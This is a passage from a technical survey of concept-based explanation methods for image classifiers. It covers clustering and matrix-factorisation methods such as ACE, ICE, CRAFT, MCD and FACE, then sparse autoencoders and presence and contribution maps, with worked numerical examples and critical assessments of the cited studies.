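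Directions found in a network's activations show what information is available to its original final layer, but the bottleneck's weights don't show how that layer uses it. If a hospital diagnoses patients with the bottleneck model, the weights are part of the model that made the decision. If it keeps the original network and uses the bottleneck only to explain that network's diagnoses, someone has to check how often the two models agree and whether both change their answer when an attribute is removed from the image.

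## How are attributes discovered by clustering and matrix factorisation?

The attributes an algorithm discovers depend on how it divides photographs into regions and how it groups those regions.

### Clustering image segments

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE) in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. ACE produces a list of attributes for one class. They applied it to Inception-V3 and 100 ImageNet classes, with 50 training photographs per class.

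ACE first cuts each photograph into segments of similar colour. It does this three times, producing 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, object parts and textures. It then enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the space around it with grey and records the network's activation at a late layer.

ACE then runs k-means clustering, which assigns each activation to the nearest of 25 centres, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre and discards the others as outliers. It also drops groups that come from only a few photographs, such as segments of grass from a single picture of a police van. TCAV then computes a score for each remaining group, using its segments as the example images.

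Many of the results were intuitive. For example, the lettering on a police van was important for classifying it, while the asphalt under it was not. For "basketball", the players' jerseys were the most important attribute, ahead of the ball, and 48 of the 50 training photographs that the researchers inspected contained a jersey.

Ghorbani and colleagues also pasted examples of a class's four most important attributes at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. For these classes, the network evidently doesn't need the parts to be in their usual arrangement.

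Thirty people tried to find the odd one out among six images. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's attributes and 97% for hand-labelled ones. The groups therefore look consistent, but partly because ACE discards so many segments. Its settings give up to 7,250 segments per class, and it keeps at most 1,000. The method doesn't measure how much of the information used by the network was in the discarded segments.

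The way ACE prepares segments can also create artefacts. Enlarging a segment removes information about its size and can distort its proportions. The network may also respond to the grey surround, as it can to the grey patches in occlusion and deletion tests. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) point out in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* that the segmentation does not use the network, so its boundaries may not match anything the network distinguishes. Each segment can also belong to only one group, even if it shows both a wheel and the road.

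### Describing an activation as a sum

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) introduce ICE in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. The method runs whole photographs, rather than segments, through the network and treats each cell of the last grid as a region. It then uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to describe each cell's activation as a mixture of attributes.

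Suppose the matrix $A$ has one row for each region and one column for each channel. NMF approximates it by the product of two smaller matrices that contain no negative numbers:

$$A \approx UW^{\mathsf T},\qquad U \ge 0,\quad W \ge 0$$

The columns of $W$ are a bank of directions, one for each attribute. Each row of $U$ holds one region's coefficients, which give the amount of each attribute in that region. For example, with the directions (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the activation (4, 3, 5) has coefficients 2 and 3:

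$$2\,(2,0,1) + 3\,(0,1,1) = (4,0,2) + (0,3,3) = (4,3,5)$$

Real activations rarely fit exactly, so the algorithm minimises the sum of squared differences between $A$ and $UW^{\mathsf T}$. A standard method alternates between two easier problems, finding the best coefficients for fixed directions and then the best directions for fixed coefficients. To analyse a new photograph, we keep the directions fixed and solve only for the coefficients.

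Allowing no negative numbers suits layers that end in a ReLU, whose outputs are never negative. It also means that attributes can only add to an activation and never cancel each other. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older technique, allows negative coefficients. It finds perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation as possible. We can also view k-means as a factorisation in which each region has a coefficient of 1 for one centre and 0 for the others.

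Zhang and colleagues compared the three techniques in two ways. They first passed each technique's approximation of the activations through the rest of the network and checked how often the network's prediction stayed the same. PCA preserved the prediction most often, NMF almost as often, and k-means least often.

They then showed 157 people a photograph with one attribute highlighted and asked which of five sets of examples it belonged to. The table shows how often the participants chose correctly; random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

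| | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Inception-V3, ImageNet | ResNet-50, birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 74.4% | 62.6% | 81.1% |
| k-means | 66.3% | 44.8% | 78.6% |
| PCA | 37.8% | 40.0% | 57.0% |

NMF was clearly better than PCA for all three networks, but its advantage over k-means was significant only for Inception-V3. The k-means version clustered grid cells rather than resized segments, so the study doesn't test ACE itself. The study's strongest result is that the technique with the most faithful approximation produced the attributes people found hardest to recognise.

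### Different factorisations can fit equally well

Other directions besides (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) can also reproduce the activation in the example. For instance, we can replace the first direction with the sum of the two, (2, 1, 2), and still get an exact fit. The table shows the coefficients for that activation and a second one.

| Activation | Coefficients for (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) | Coefficients for (2, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1) |
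|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 5) | 2 and 3 | 2 and 1 |
| (2, 4, 5) | 1 and 4 | 1 and 3 |

If (2, 0, 1) stands for a saw blade and (0, 1, 1) for trees, then their sum, (2, 1, 2), stands for a blade in front of trees. Both factorisations fit the data perfectly, but they differ in what the attributes are and how much of "trees" each region contains.

A region that shows the blade alone would rule out the second pair of directions. Its activation might be (2, 0, 1), which that pair can only produce with coefficients of 1 and −1, and NMF doesn't allow negative coefficients. The method therefore separates attributes more reliably when some regions contain one without the other. If the blade never appears without trees behind it, the mixed direction still fits the data.

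Results can also vary because the alternating algorithm finds a solution that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best one overall. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that NMF, as they use it, isn't guaranteed to give a unique answer. In tests that removed or restored attributes, their scores varied little between runs, which is reassuring, but similar scores don't prove that the directions were the same. Comparing the directions across several runs would be a more direct check.

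### Crops, and splitting a mixed attribute

CRAFT, the method that found the dirt and ski pants in "Man on the Moon", applies NMF to crops of photographs. It enlarges each crop to the input size and averages its activations over the grid, which gives one row of $A$ per crop. The enlarged crop fills the input, so it doesn't have the grey surround that ACE uses. Fel and colleagues argue that crops are also familiar inputs for modern networks, because their training includes them. A crop usually contains more than one thing, and NMF can represent this by giving the crop several nonzero coefficients.

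They also criticise ICE for treating grass at the top of an image as a different attribute from grass at the bottom. ICE's equations don't support this criticism, since each cell is a separate row of $A$ and two cells with the same activation get the same coefficients wherever they are. Two patches of grass might still have different activations because their surroundings differ.

A more important difference is which photographs each method uses. To explain "shovel", CRAFT uses the photographs that the network labels "shovel". These would include the astronaut but not a real shovel that the network labels "broom". ACE uses training photographs that people assigned to the class. Fel and colleagues select photographs by the network's predictions because they want to explain the model rather than the human labels, and because using only correctly classified photographs could hide biases and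 errors.

CRAFT can also split an attribute that people don't understand. Activations for images of the same class become more alike towards the end of a network, since the final layer has to separate that class from all the others. Attributes that were distinct in earlier layers may therefore merge into one direction. To separate them, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for the unclear attribute, computes their activations at an earlier layer and applies NMF again. This gives several narrower attributes, which it can split again the same way.

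Fel and colleagues tested this recursion with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople. Participants saw five crops from one class and looked for the one that belonged to a different attribute. Recursion raised the experts' accuracy from 70.19% to 74.81% and the laypeople's from 61.08% to 67.03%. Only the laypeople's improvement was significant ($p$ = 0.043, versus 0.18 for experts), so the evidence that recursion makes attributes more coherent is modest.

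In a second test, participants saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with examples of the original attribute or the narrower one. About 75% of choices in both groups favoured the narrower one. This result is clearer but less surprising, because a smaller group of similar crops will usually look like a better match. It doesn't show that the network treats the narrower attributes separately.

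### From directions to subspaces

ICE and CRAFT represent each attribute by a single direction. Vielhaben and colleagues argue that this can split one attribute into several. Their method, Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), represents each attribute by a linear subspace, which can be a line, a plane or a space with more dimensions. Suppose two patches of a police van's windows have the activations (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). These point in different directions, but both lie in the plane of the first two channels, which MCD can treat as one attribute.

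MCD finds the subspaces by writing each cell's activation as a combination of as few other activations as possible. Activations in the same subspace can be built from one another, so these combinations show which ones belong together. MCD clusters the activations accordingly and uses PCA to find each cluster's main directions. Anything outside all of the subspaces goes into a remainder.

The method has a rule for the number of attributes, which it bases on the weight vector $w$ that the final layer uses for a class. If $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to all the attributes, the completeness score is

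$$\eta = 1 - \frac{|w_\perp|^2}{|w|^2}$$

If the weights are (3, 0, 4) and the attributes span the first two channels, $w_\perp$ is (0, 0, 4) and the score is 1 − 16/25 = 0.36. Vielhaben and colleagues chose the number of attributes for each class so that the score reached 0.5. They also chose this threshold, which left half of the squared length of the weight vector outside the span of the attributes.

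One experiment compared MCD with ACE and with a version of MCD that used k-means. It removed attributes, starting with the most relevant, from photographs of ten ImageNet classes and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. It measured a ResNet-50's accuracy against the share of the image removed, because removing five large attributes damages a photograph more than removing five small ones. Accuracy fell fastest with MCD.

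Methods with perpendicular attributes, including PCA, found only one attribute that mattered, and removing others as well had little effect. Vielhaben and colleagues label the PCA version "ICE", but Zhang and colleagues had recommended NMF because people found PCA's directions hard to interpret. The experiment therefore doesn't show that MCD is more faithful than ICE with NMF.

### Better segments

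MCD's evaluation did not test whether people understood the attributes. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues tested this in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* and proposed a modified method, HU-MCD, which returns to using segments but takes them from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines objects and their parts.

HU-MCD also avoids the grey surround. It passes the segment's mask through the network along with the photograph, and after the first layer it excludes activations that come only from outside the mask. The first layer still processes a narrow band around the segment, since removing it would erase the shape of small objects. For segments that cover more than a quarter of the image, the method shrinks the mask so that a background segment doesn't reveal the outline of the object in front.

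Grobrügge and colleagues asked 41 people to match a highlighted region to one of five sets of examples, as in the ICE study. Here, however, participants could choose up to three sets or none. They also marked which attributes they recognised and described each in one or two words. The last column counts only recognised attributes that the participant described differently from the others in the same question.

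| | Matched correctly | Recognised | Recognised and described differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% |

People recognised half of MCD's attributes but often couldn't tell them apart, because the attributes of a class looked so similar. HU-MCD did much better on every measure. When the researchers removed or restored attributes in order of importance, HU-MCD's results were also better than ACE's and similar to or better than MCD's. Neither comparison included ICE or CRAFT.

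Some of the gain in recognition probably comes from SAM rather than from the network under study. SAM's training data included outlines drawn by people, so its segments tend to follow objects that people would name. If a classifier responds to a texture that runs across a door and the wall beside it, HU-MCD still splits the texture at the edge of the door. HU-MCD's attributes may therefore be easier to recognise than the patterns the classifier uses.

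### Tying the factorisation to the predictions

A close approximation of the activations can still change the network's prediction. Suppose a network with two classes has the activation (10, 0.4), and the logit of the correct class exceeds the other logit by $20a_2 - 4$, where $a_2$ is the second number. The difference is 4, so the probability of the correct class is 0.98. If a factorisation approximates the activation as (10, 0.1), the result is close to the original, but the difference becomes −2 and the probability drops to 0.12.

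Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, therefore add a penalty to the usual objective of NMF:

$$\min_{U\ge 0,\;W\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\|A - UW^{\mathsf T}\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the network's class probabilities for the original and approximated activations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far $q$ is from $p$ and is zero when they are identical. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

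The problem occurs in practice. For train photographs that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly, its predictions stayed correct for only 40% of CRAFT's approximations, compared with all of FACE's. The next table gives the main results for the same type of network on ImageNet. The deletion score is the area above the accuracy curve, so higher scores are better for both deletion and insertion.

| | Reconstruction error | Divergence of predictions | Deletion | Insertion |
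|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 | 0.908 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 | 0.932 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 | 0.969 |

ICE reproduced the activations best and the predictions worst, which supports the argument for the penalty. FACE's low divergence is less informative because FACE minimises it directly. Its lead on deletion and insertion is better evidence, since neither score is part of the objective. But the researchers used only correctly classified photographs, so the results don't show whether FACE explains a network's errors well.

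The penalty also doesn't make the factorisation unique. Both factorisations of (4, 3, 5) reproduce it exactly, so the network makes the same prediction for each and the divergence is zero. The penalty affects which information the approximation keeps, but it is the same for any two factorisations with the same product, even if their directions differ.

In one example from Bhusal and colleagues, for the class "gray hair" in a dataset of celebrity faces, CRAFT's top attribute showed hair, ICE's showed the forehead and FACE's showed facial features. They conclude that the network relies on facial features. It may, but a better match between predictions doesn't prove it. Changing the hair colour and the face separately would test the claim directly. Bhusal and colleagues also did not study whether people understand FACE's attributes.

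### What the user still decides

These methods all leave the choice of layer to the user. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers and found that earlier ones grouped segments better by texture and colour and later ones by object, so they chose a compromise between the two. Zhang and colleagues prefer the last grid, where, in networks such as ResNet-50, a direction has the same effect on the logit for every image. CRAFT's recursion makes the initial choice of layer less critical, but the user still decides which attributes to split.

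Factorising each class separately gives each its own bank, so "jeans" for "chain saw" and "jeans" for another class may be different directions. Comparing them requires analysing photographs from both classes together, which MCD allows.

No single number of attributes is correct in general. ACE starts with 25 clusters, FACE follows CRAFT in using 25 directions, and HU-MCD uses the average number of segments per photograph. In FACE's experiments on ImageNet, deletion and insertion scores rose sharply between 5 and 25 directions and then levelled off, so 25 is a reasonable setting. This doesn't mean that the network uses 25 attributes for each class.

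If the number of clusters or directions is too low, unrelated things can share one. If it is too high, one attribute may appear several times. ACE, for example, listed calm, wavy and shiny water as three attributes, and Ghorbani and colleagues couldn't say whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether the three groups should be one. When the number increases, PCA keeps its existing directions and adds more, but NMF computes a new set, so an attribute found with 10 directions may not appear among 15.

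Finally, someone has to name each discovered attribute, usually by looking at the crops or segments with the highest coefficients. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe each of ACE's attributes in one word, an average of 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one attribute, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The difference matters because a network that responds to faces should not respond to a person seen from behind.

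People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have understood an attribute. In the ICE study of the ImageNet ResNet-50, participants who saw PCA's attributes were right only half as often as those who saw NMF's, but both groups reported 78% confidence. Fel and colleagues warn that some attributes are hard to label and that naming them can introduce confirmation bias. They suggest using captioning models to describe the crops, but a caption would also be an interpretation. To choose between the labels "person" and "face", a researcher could collect photographs of people from behind and close-ups of faces, and compare the attribute's coefficients on the two sets.

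## What do sparse autoencoders add to the discovery of attributes?

The factorisations above usually produce a few dozen directions for one class at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns hundreds or thousands of directions from photographs of every kind and describes each activation as a sum of only a few of them. Researchers first used SAEs to interpret language models and now also use them on vision transformers such as CLIP and DINOv2, whose activations can be used for many tasks.

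### Several attributes in one channel

Network Dissection found channels that match a single attribute, but many channels are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A layer with 768 channels can have only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than 768 attributes if their directions overlap. The overlap causes little interference as long as few of the attributes occur in the same patch.

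Suppose a layer has two channels and the network represents stripes by the direction (1, 0), fur by (0, 1) and water by (0.6, 0.8). The first channel responds to stripes and water, and the second to fur and water. The activation (3, 4) could mean 3 units of stripes and 4 of fur, or 5 units of water. An SAE is trained to use few attributes, so it represents this activation as water. This is a good guess if most patches contain few attributes, but wrong for a patch of striped fur with the same activation.

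Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that whether a unit has several meanings depends on human vocabulary. A unit that responds to tigers and cars may detect a single pattern that people have no word for. Splitting it into "tiger" and "car" would make it easier to name but hide what the network does.

### Encoding one activation by hand

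An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of coefficients $z$, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

Each direction $d_k$ is one entry of the dictionary. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per entry, which sets how strongly that entry responds to $x$, and $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned constants. In the original version, $\sigma$ is a ReLU and training minimises

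$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_k |z_k|$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. A Top-K SAE instead keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need the second term.

The table shows how a Top-K SAE that keeps one entry encodes the activation (3, 4). The constants are zero, and each encoder row equals its entry's direction.

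| Entry | Direction | Score | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Fur | (0, 1) | 4 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Water | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 | 5 | (3, 4) |

The result is exactly (3, 4). With the same weights, a ReLU SAE would keep all three scores and produce (6, 8), so it has to learn an encoder that switches off stripes and fur. The penalty favours this because water alone reconstructs the activation as perfectly as stripes and fur together, but with a penalty of $5\lambda$ instead of $7\lambda$.

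### What changes compared with matrix factorisation

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) formulates k-means, PCA, NMF and SAEs as the same factorisation problem with different constraints. An SAE limits the number of nonzero coefficients and computes them with a small network.

Unlike plain NMF, SAEs can represent negative activations, which transformer layers usually produce. An SAE's coefficients are never negative, but its directions can contain negative numbers. If the direction for water were (−0.6, 0.8), a coefficient of 5 would give (−3, 4). Some variants of NMF also allow negative activations. Fel and colleagues compared SAEs with two of these variants on four vision models, and the SAEs reproduced the activations more accurately for the same number of nonzero coefficients.

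SAEs also scale better. They train on small batches, so the training data can include hundreds of millions of patches, and encoding a new photograph takes a single pass through the encoder.

All classes share one dictionary, so an entry's coefficients can be compared across classes. Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, used this to find distinctive body parts of insects. They looked for entries active more often in one species than in its genus as a whole, then had a vision-language model describe the regions where those entries were active. This produced 80,000 descriptions for 19,000 photographs.

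However, SAEs produce a much longer list to interpret. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs with 3,072 or 6,144 dictionary entries on DINOv2 and SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. On average, between 76 and 552 entries were active on a single patch. Even the lowest figure is more than twice Ramaswamy and colleagues' limit of 32 attributes. An SAE can therefore be sparse relative to its dictionary and still give an explanation too long to read.

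### Comparing entries with human labels

The training objective does not require a dictionary entry to match an attribute that people recognise. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured how often entries match one, using 312 labelled attributes of birds and 80 labelled kinds of object in everyday scenes. They trained four types of SAE on whole-image activations from CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries.

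Two common failures, splitting and absorption, complicate the comparison. In splitting, one attribute is spread over several entries. In absorption, a general entry stays inactive on cases that a more specialised entry covers. For example, an entry for birds might be inactive on penguins if penguins have their own entry. Klotz and colleagues therefore matched each label to up to three entries and counted the attribute as detected if any of them was active.

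The researchers measured how well entries match a label with the F1 score, which is high when the entries are active on most photographs with the label and few without it. Suppose 100 photographs show stripes. One entry is active on 50 of them, a second is active on 40 of the remaining 50, and neither is active on any other photograph. The first entry alone scores 0.67. The two together score 0.95, because a photograph counts as detected if either entry is active. This rule doesn't suit every kind of splitting. In the researchers' example, "striped belly" splits into an entry for stripes and an entry for the belly. Detecting a striped belly would then require both entries to be active, but the rule accepts either.

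A match may also arise because two attributes tend to occur together. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to change one attribute at a time, for example turning a bird's plain breast into a spotted one. They obtained 2,933 pairs of bird photographs and 2,534 pairs of scenes with one kind of object removed. The edit score measures how consistently the entries matched to an added attribute switch on and those matched to a removed attribute switch off.

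An untrained SAE and random coefficients both had edit scores close to zero, so the score reflects something that training produces. Three scores from earlier research did worse on this check, and one was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

All the SAEs matched the labels much less closely than linear classifiers trained on them. The activations therefore contained information about the attributes that no small group of entries captured. Larger dictionaries didn't reliably help. For Top-K SAEs on birds, the match improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 entries, but the edit score peaked early and then fell sharply. An entry can therefore match a label on existing photographs but fail to respond when only that attribute changes. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

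Some of the edited photographs are flawed, and in a blind check the researchers rejected 10.7% of the bird pairs that an automatic filter had accepted. As in Network Dissection, an entry without a match may also represent something that nobody labelled.

### Can a language model describe the entries?

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested SAEs without attribute labels. They divided each photograph into a 4 by 4 grid and had a vision-language model caption every cell. To explain an entry, a language model read the captions and the entry's coefficients for five photographs on which it was strongly active, and wrote a short explanation. The language model then predicted the entry's coefficients for ten more photographs, using only this explanation and the new photographs' captions. The entry's score is the correlation between the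 predicted and actual coefficients.

They trained 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three datasets, three vision models and three types of SAE. The table gives the range for each type. Matching pursuit picks entries one at a time, choosing each to fit what the previous ones left unexplained.

| Type of SAE | Entries active | Variance reproduced | Mean explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.93–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 |
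| Top-K | 20% | 0.90–0.99 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.89–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 |

All 27 autoencoders reproduced the activations well, but their explanation scores ranged from near zero to moderate. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations accurately even when its entries are hard to describe. The explanation score also did not correlate strongly with any other standard measure, including one designed to detect entries with a single meaning.

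The ReLU results should be treated with caution, because an SAE with half its entries active is not very sparse. A measure of the overlap between dictionary directions was also identical to four decimal places across all three datasets with the same vision model, which suggests that training barely moved the directions from their random starting point. Yet some of the ReLU SAEs had higher explanation scores than any Top-K SAE.

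When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, one SAE's score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depended on what the captions described. The comparison with people is weaker evidence. The survey covered only two entries, and across 14 photographs the language model's scores correlated with those of human participants at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). A low score may also mean that a caption left out the relevant detail.

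### Random directions as a baseline

If an SAE's dictionary reveals how a network represents attributes, an SAE with random directions should do much worse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested this on language models with three baselines. The first fixed the dictionary directions at random values and trained only the encoder. The second fixed the encoder rows and trained the rest. The third let the directions move but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

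The baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and on finding single entries that predict a labelled property (0.69 versus 0.72). They did as well as the SAEs when the researchers edited entries to change specific facts in the model's output (0.73 versus 0.72).

Part of the explanation is that an entry has two sets of weights. The encoder row determines which inputs activate it, and the dictionary direction determines what it adds to the activation. Even when the directions are random, the encoder can still learn to respond to a recognisable set of inputs. The third baseline is also less random than a reader might expect, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a learned component of length 0.6.

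Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the directions, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth type, Top-K, recovered 43%. Almost all the directions that the SAEs found were common ones. If the same is true of photographs, an SAE could easily miss a rare shortcut, such as a watermark in a few hundred training images.

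The vision experiments do not show whether these results also hold for vision models. Klotz and colleagues' edit score distinguishes trained SAEs from completely untrained ones, but they did not test it on partly frozen SAEs, which are much harder to distinguish from fully trained ones.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. To compare dictionaries from two seeds, Fel and colleagues pair the entries one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity. For Top-K SAEs trained on more than 250 million patches from DINOv2, this average was only about 0.5. They interpret this as roughly half the attributes staying the same and the other half being new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every pair had a similarity of 0.5, in which case no attribute would have stayed the same.

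To make directions more consistent across random seeds, the Archetypal SAE requires each one to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For example, the activations (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4) with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give the direction (3, 2). No allowed weights give (−1, 2), which lies outside the region the data covers. An ordinary SAE could use such a direction, and different seeds could lead to different ones. A relaxed version of the Archetypal SAE allows directions slightly outside the region.

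Fel and colleagues report that Archetypal SAEs are about as stable as the older factorisation methods, and that the relaxed version reproduces activations as well as standard SAEs. Li cites later research by Brzozowski and Chung that traced this stability to how the SAEs are initialised and the metric used to score it, so the archetypal constraint may contribute less to it. Stability is also a limited goal, since a method can return the same misleading dictionary every time.

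### Does removing an entry have the same effect in another SAE?

Two entries can have similar directions and still be active on different patches. Li therefore compared what happens when they are removed. Removing an entry, or ablating it, means subtracting its contribution $z_k d_k$ from every patch and running the rest of the network. Li did this for an entry in one SAE, then separately for its partner in an SAE from another seed. If $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are the resulting changes in the vision model's output, the error is

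$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

where the sums run over the test images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A second change in the same direction as the first but half as large would just pass. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and tested 2,560 pairs per setting.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the dictionary | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
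| Average entries active per patch | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that passed | 12% | 41% | 70% |
| Entries that passed in all four other SAEs | 8% | 33% | 58% |

No pair passed when Li fixed the second SAE's directions at random values or shuffled the partners, so the successes are very unlikely to be due to chance. But in the first setting, most edits would have a different effect with another seed. The settings differ in several ways, so the table doesn't show whether the layer, the vision model or the number of active entries causes the differences in results.

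The errors come partly from the coefficients. At the edited layer, before the rest of the network runs, the error equals

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of their coefficients across patches, and $r$ is the ratio of the coefficients' overall sizes. With identical directions ($c=1$), equal sizes ($r=1$) and $\rho=0.8$, the error is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, which is too high to pass. Checking this quantity against the same limit of 0.25 predicted the result of the full test for all but 1.3% of pairs or fewer in each setting.

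Splitting explains few of the failures. When Li replaced the single partner with the best weighted sum of all the second SAE's entries, the number of passes rose only from 304 to 345 in the first setting and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the third. Li trained the SAEs on just 4,000 photographs, or about a million patches, so more data might help, but the dictionaries that Fel and colleagues compared also differed greatly even though they were trained on far more data.

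### From reading an entry to changing it

An entry's top examples, the photographs or regions where its coefficient is highest, can't show which property it represents when several properties occur together. In *From Activation to Intervention*, for example, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) found an entry whose top examples showed birds with pale tail feathers. The entry might have represented the tail's colour, the tail's pose or the bird being in flight.

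To find out, they changed the entry's coefficient and turned the edited activations back into a picture. For a patch with activation $h$, the edit is

$$h' = h + (\gamma-1)\,z_k d_k$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the entry, as in Li's test, and setting it to 2 doubles its contribution. The rest of the activation stays the same, including whatever the SAE failed to reproduce. A separately trained decoder then generates an image from the edited patches. Increasing the coefficient turned the tail white, which favours colour over the other two explanations.

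An entry's top examples show what activates it, and an intervention shows what its direction adds to the activation. The two can differ because the encoder row and the direction are separate weights.

Gu and colleagues measured how much the edited pictures help. They gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a vision-language model, different kinds of evidence about an entry and asked which of two new photographs had the higher coefficient for that entry. The test covered 1,000 entries with five pairs of photographs each, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the accuracy for SAEs trained on DINOv3. "Bottom examples" are photographs with low coefficients.

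| Evidence | NABirds | CUB birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top examples and edited pictures | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and bottom examples | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Edited pictures helped a little on birds and cars, where the differences between classes are subtle, but not on ImageNet. Bottom examples helped more in every column and are much easier to obtain. However, this test may undervalue interventions because it is about what activates an entry, which top and bottom examples show directly.

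The edited pictures also depend on the decoder that draws them. When Gu and colleagues ran the pictures through the vision model again, the entry's coefficient had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. The decoder can't turn the additional list, which gathers information from the whole image, into a picture. To edit an entry for that list, they found the patch entries that most affected it and edited those together, which moved the coefficient in the intended direction in 87.0% of cases. For one such entry in an SAE trained on photographs of cars, the edits consistently made the headlights taller and brighter.

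## Where in an image is an attribute, and where does it count?

When an attribute has a coefficient for each patch, we can plot the coefficients as a presence map, which shows where the attribute is. A contribution map shows how much the attribute in each patch raises or lowers the output. The two maps often look alike because both are blank where the attribute is absent.

Suppose a photograph has four patches with coefficients of 3, 1, 0 and 0 for "yellow". The network computes the logit of a class by adding the coefficients and multiplying the sum by a weight of −0.5.

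| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Patch 1 is the brightest in the presence map, and it counts most strongly against the class. If a program draws both maps with absolute values and scales each to its own maximum, they become identical. A reader could then mistake the yellow patch for the reason behind the prediction.

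In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) describe a similar case in a real network. A ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch. Yellow made a large negative contribution to the score for "indigo bunting", and the network chose the correct class after they masked the yellow regions.

In the example with four patches, every patch has the same weight because the network only adds up the coefficients. If non-linear layers follow, the effect of yellow in one patch can depend on what the other patches contain. A contribution map then needs an estimate of the effect in each patch, obtained from gradients or by removing the attribute there.

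### Enlarging the coefficients

The simplest presence map arranges the patch coefficients in a grid and enlarges it to the size of the photograph. Enlarging usually smooths the values, so the map has a value of 2 halfway between patches with coefficients of 3 and 1, although the network never computed that value.

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, make such a map from a CAV. They subtract the mean activation of random images from that of the example images, then average the result over the grid, which leaves one weight $p_k$ for each channel. This removes the dependence on position that Nicolson and colleagues found in ordinary CAVs. The map is a weighted sum of the channels $A_k$, clipped at zero:

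$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k p_k A_k\Big)$$

This is the Grad-CAM formula with the attribute's weights in place of the gradients. The formula doesn't include a class, so the map is the same whichever prediction we want to explain.

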